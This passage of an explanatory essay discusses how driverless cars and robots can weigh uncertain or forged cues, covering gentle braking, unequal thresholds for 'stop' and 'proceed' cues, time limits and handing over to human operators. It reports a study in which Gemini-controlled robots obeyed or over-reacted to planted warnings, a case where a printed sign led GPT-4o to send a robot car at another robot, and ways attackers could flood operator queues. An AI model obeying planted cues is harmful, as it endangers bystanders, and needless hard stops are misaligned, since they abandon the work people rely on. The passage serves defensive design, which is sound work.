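A machine can also match its response to how certain it is and how easily it can undo the action. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h detects an obstacle that may not be real. If it brakes immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in about 14 metres. If it first spends a second gathering evidence at full speed, it needs about 28 metres. If it brakes gently during that second, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 23 metres. If the obstacle turns out not to be real, the car has lost about 7 km/h, which it can easily regain. The gentle braking also stays within the American limit for false activation.

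Easing off recovers only about a third of the distance lost by waiting, so it suits cues that are still far away. When a child runs out from behind a parked car, the extra nine metres could be fatal, so the car has to brake hard straight away.

Steinberg and Gal tested the same principle on robots by telling them that if a warning didn't match the picture, they should slow down and ask the operator. Gemini's hard stops fell from 71% to 12%, but its other disruptions rose from 6% to 41%. For a robot carrying a hot pan past a child, this is probably still an improvement, because a brief slowdown is easier to undo than an abandoned task. But an attacker who only wants to delay the work would still largely succeed.

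### Asking for more evidence to proceed than to stop

Under the decision rule given earlier, a cue to proceed should need stronger support than a cue to stop. Suppose wrongly moving off does 50 times as much harm as waiting needlessly. The machine should obey a "stop" cue if the chance that it is genuine exceeds about 2%, but a "proceed" cue only if that chance exceeds about 98%. The printed sign that led GPT-4o to tell a robot car to drive at another robot would fail this test, since a distance sensor would have contradicted it.

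One objection to a 2% threshold is that it lets almost anyone stop the machine. Steinberg and Gal estimate that a five-dollar loudspeaker would be enough for their attack, and activists in San Francisco used traffic cones to stop robotaxis. If one planted cue stops a hundred robotaxis and blocks a street that ambulances need, a false alarm does far more harm than the threshold accounts for. If wrongly moving off were only five times as harmful as stopping, the threshold for "stop" would rise to about 17%. The cars would then ignore more false cues, but also more real ones, so an attacker could make a fleet less responsive by stopping it often enough.

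Limiting how long a cue can hold the machine avoids some of this damage. An ordinary stop sign already limits the wait, because a driver may go on once the way is clear. A forged stop sign therefore delays each car by a few seconds, whereas a forged "road closed" sign could hold a car indefinitely. A stopped car can take longer to gather evidence because it is no longer covering ground, but after a set time it could look for another route or ask an operator.

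It isn't always clear which cue is safer to follow. A police officer waving a car off a railway crossing is telling it to move, and waiting to verify the signal could be fatal. The machine has to compare the dangers of moving and of staying put, because the wording of a sign doesn't show which is safer.

### Handing over to a person

When its sources conflict, a machine can refer the decision to a human. The American braking standard requires a simple form of this. The car must show the driver a warning light if dirt on a sensor stops the system from meeting its performance requirements. A driverless car can send pictures to a remote operator, who may recognise a crude forgery at once.

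A person helps only if they have enough time and are paying attention. The operator in the Tempe crash was watching a phone, and a remote assistant in the Austin school-bus case gave the wrong answer. Steinberg and Gal also warn that needless alerts could lead a robot's operators to ignore real ones.

An attacker can also create many conflicts at once. Suppose a forged sign stops 200 robotaxis, ten operators are on duty, and each case takes an operator 30 seconds. The last car would wait ten minutes for an answer, and a car with a genuine emergency might be stuck in the same queue. The company could let one operator's decision release every car held by the same sign, but if the sign were real, a single mistaken decision would send all of them past it.
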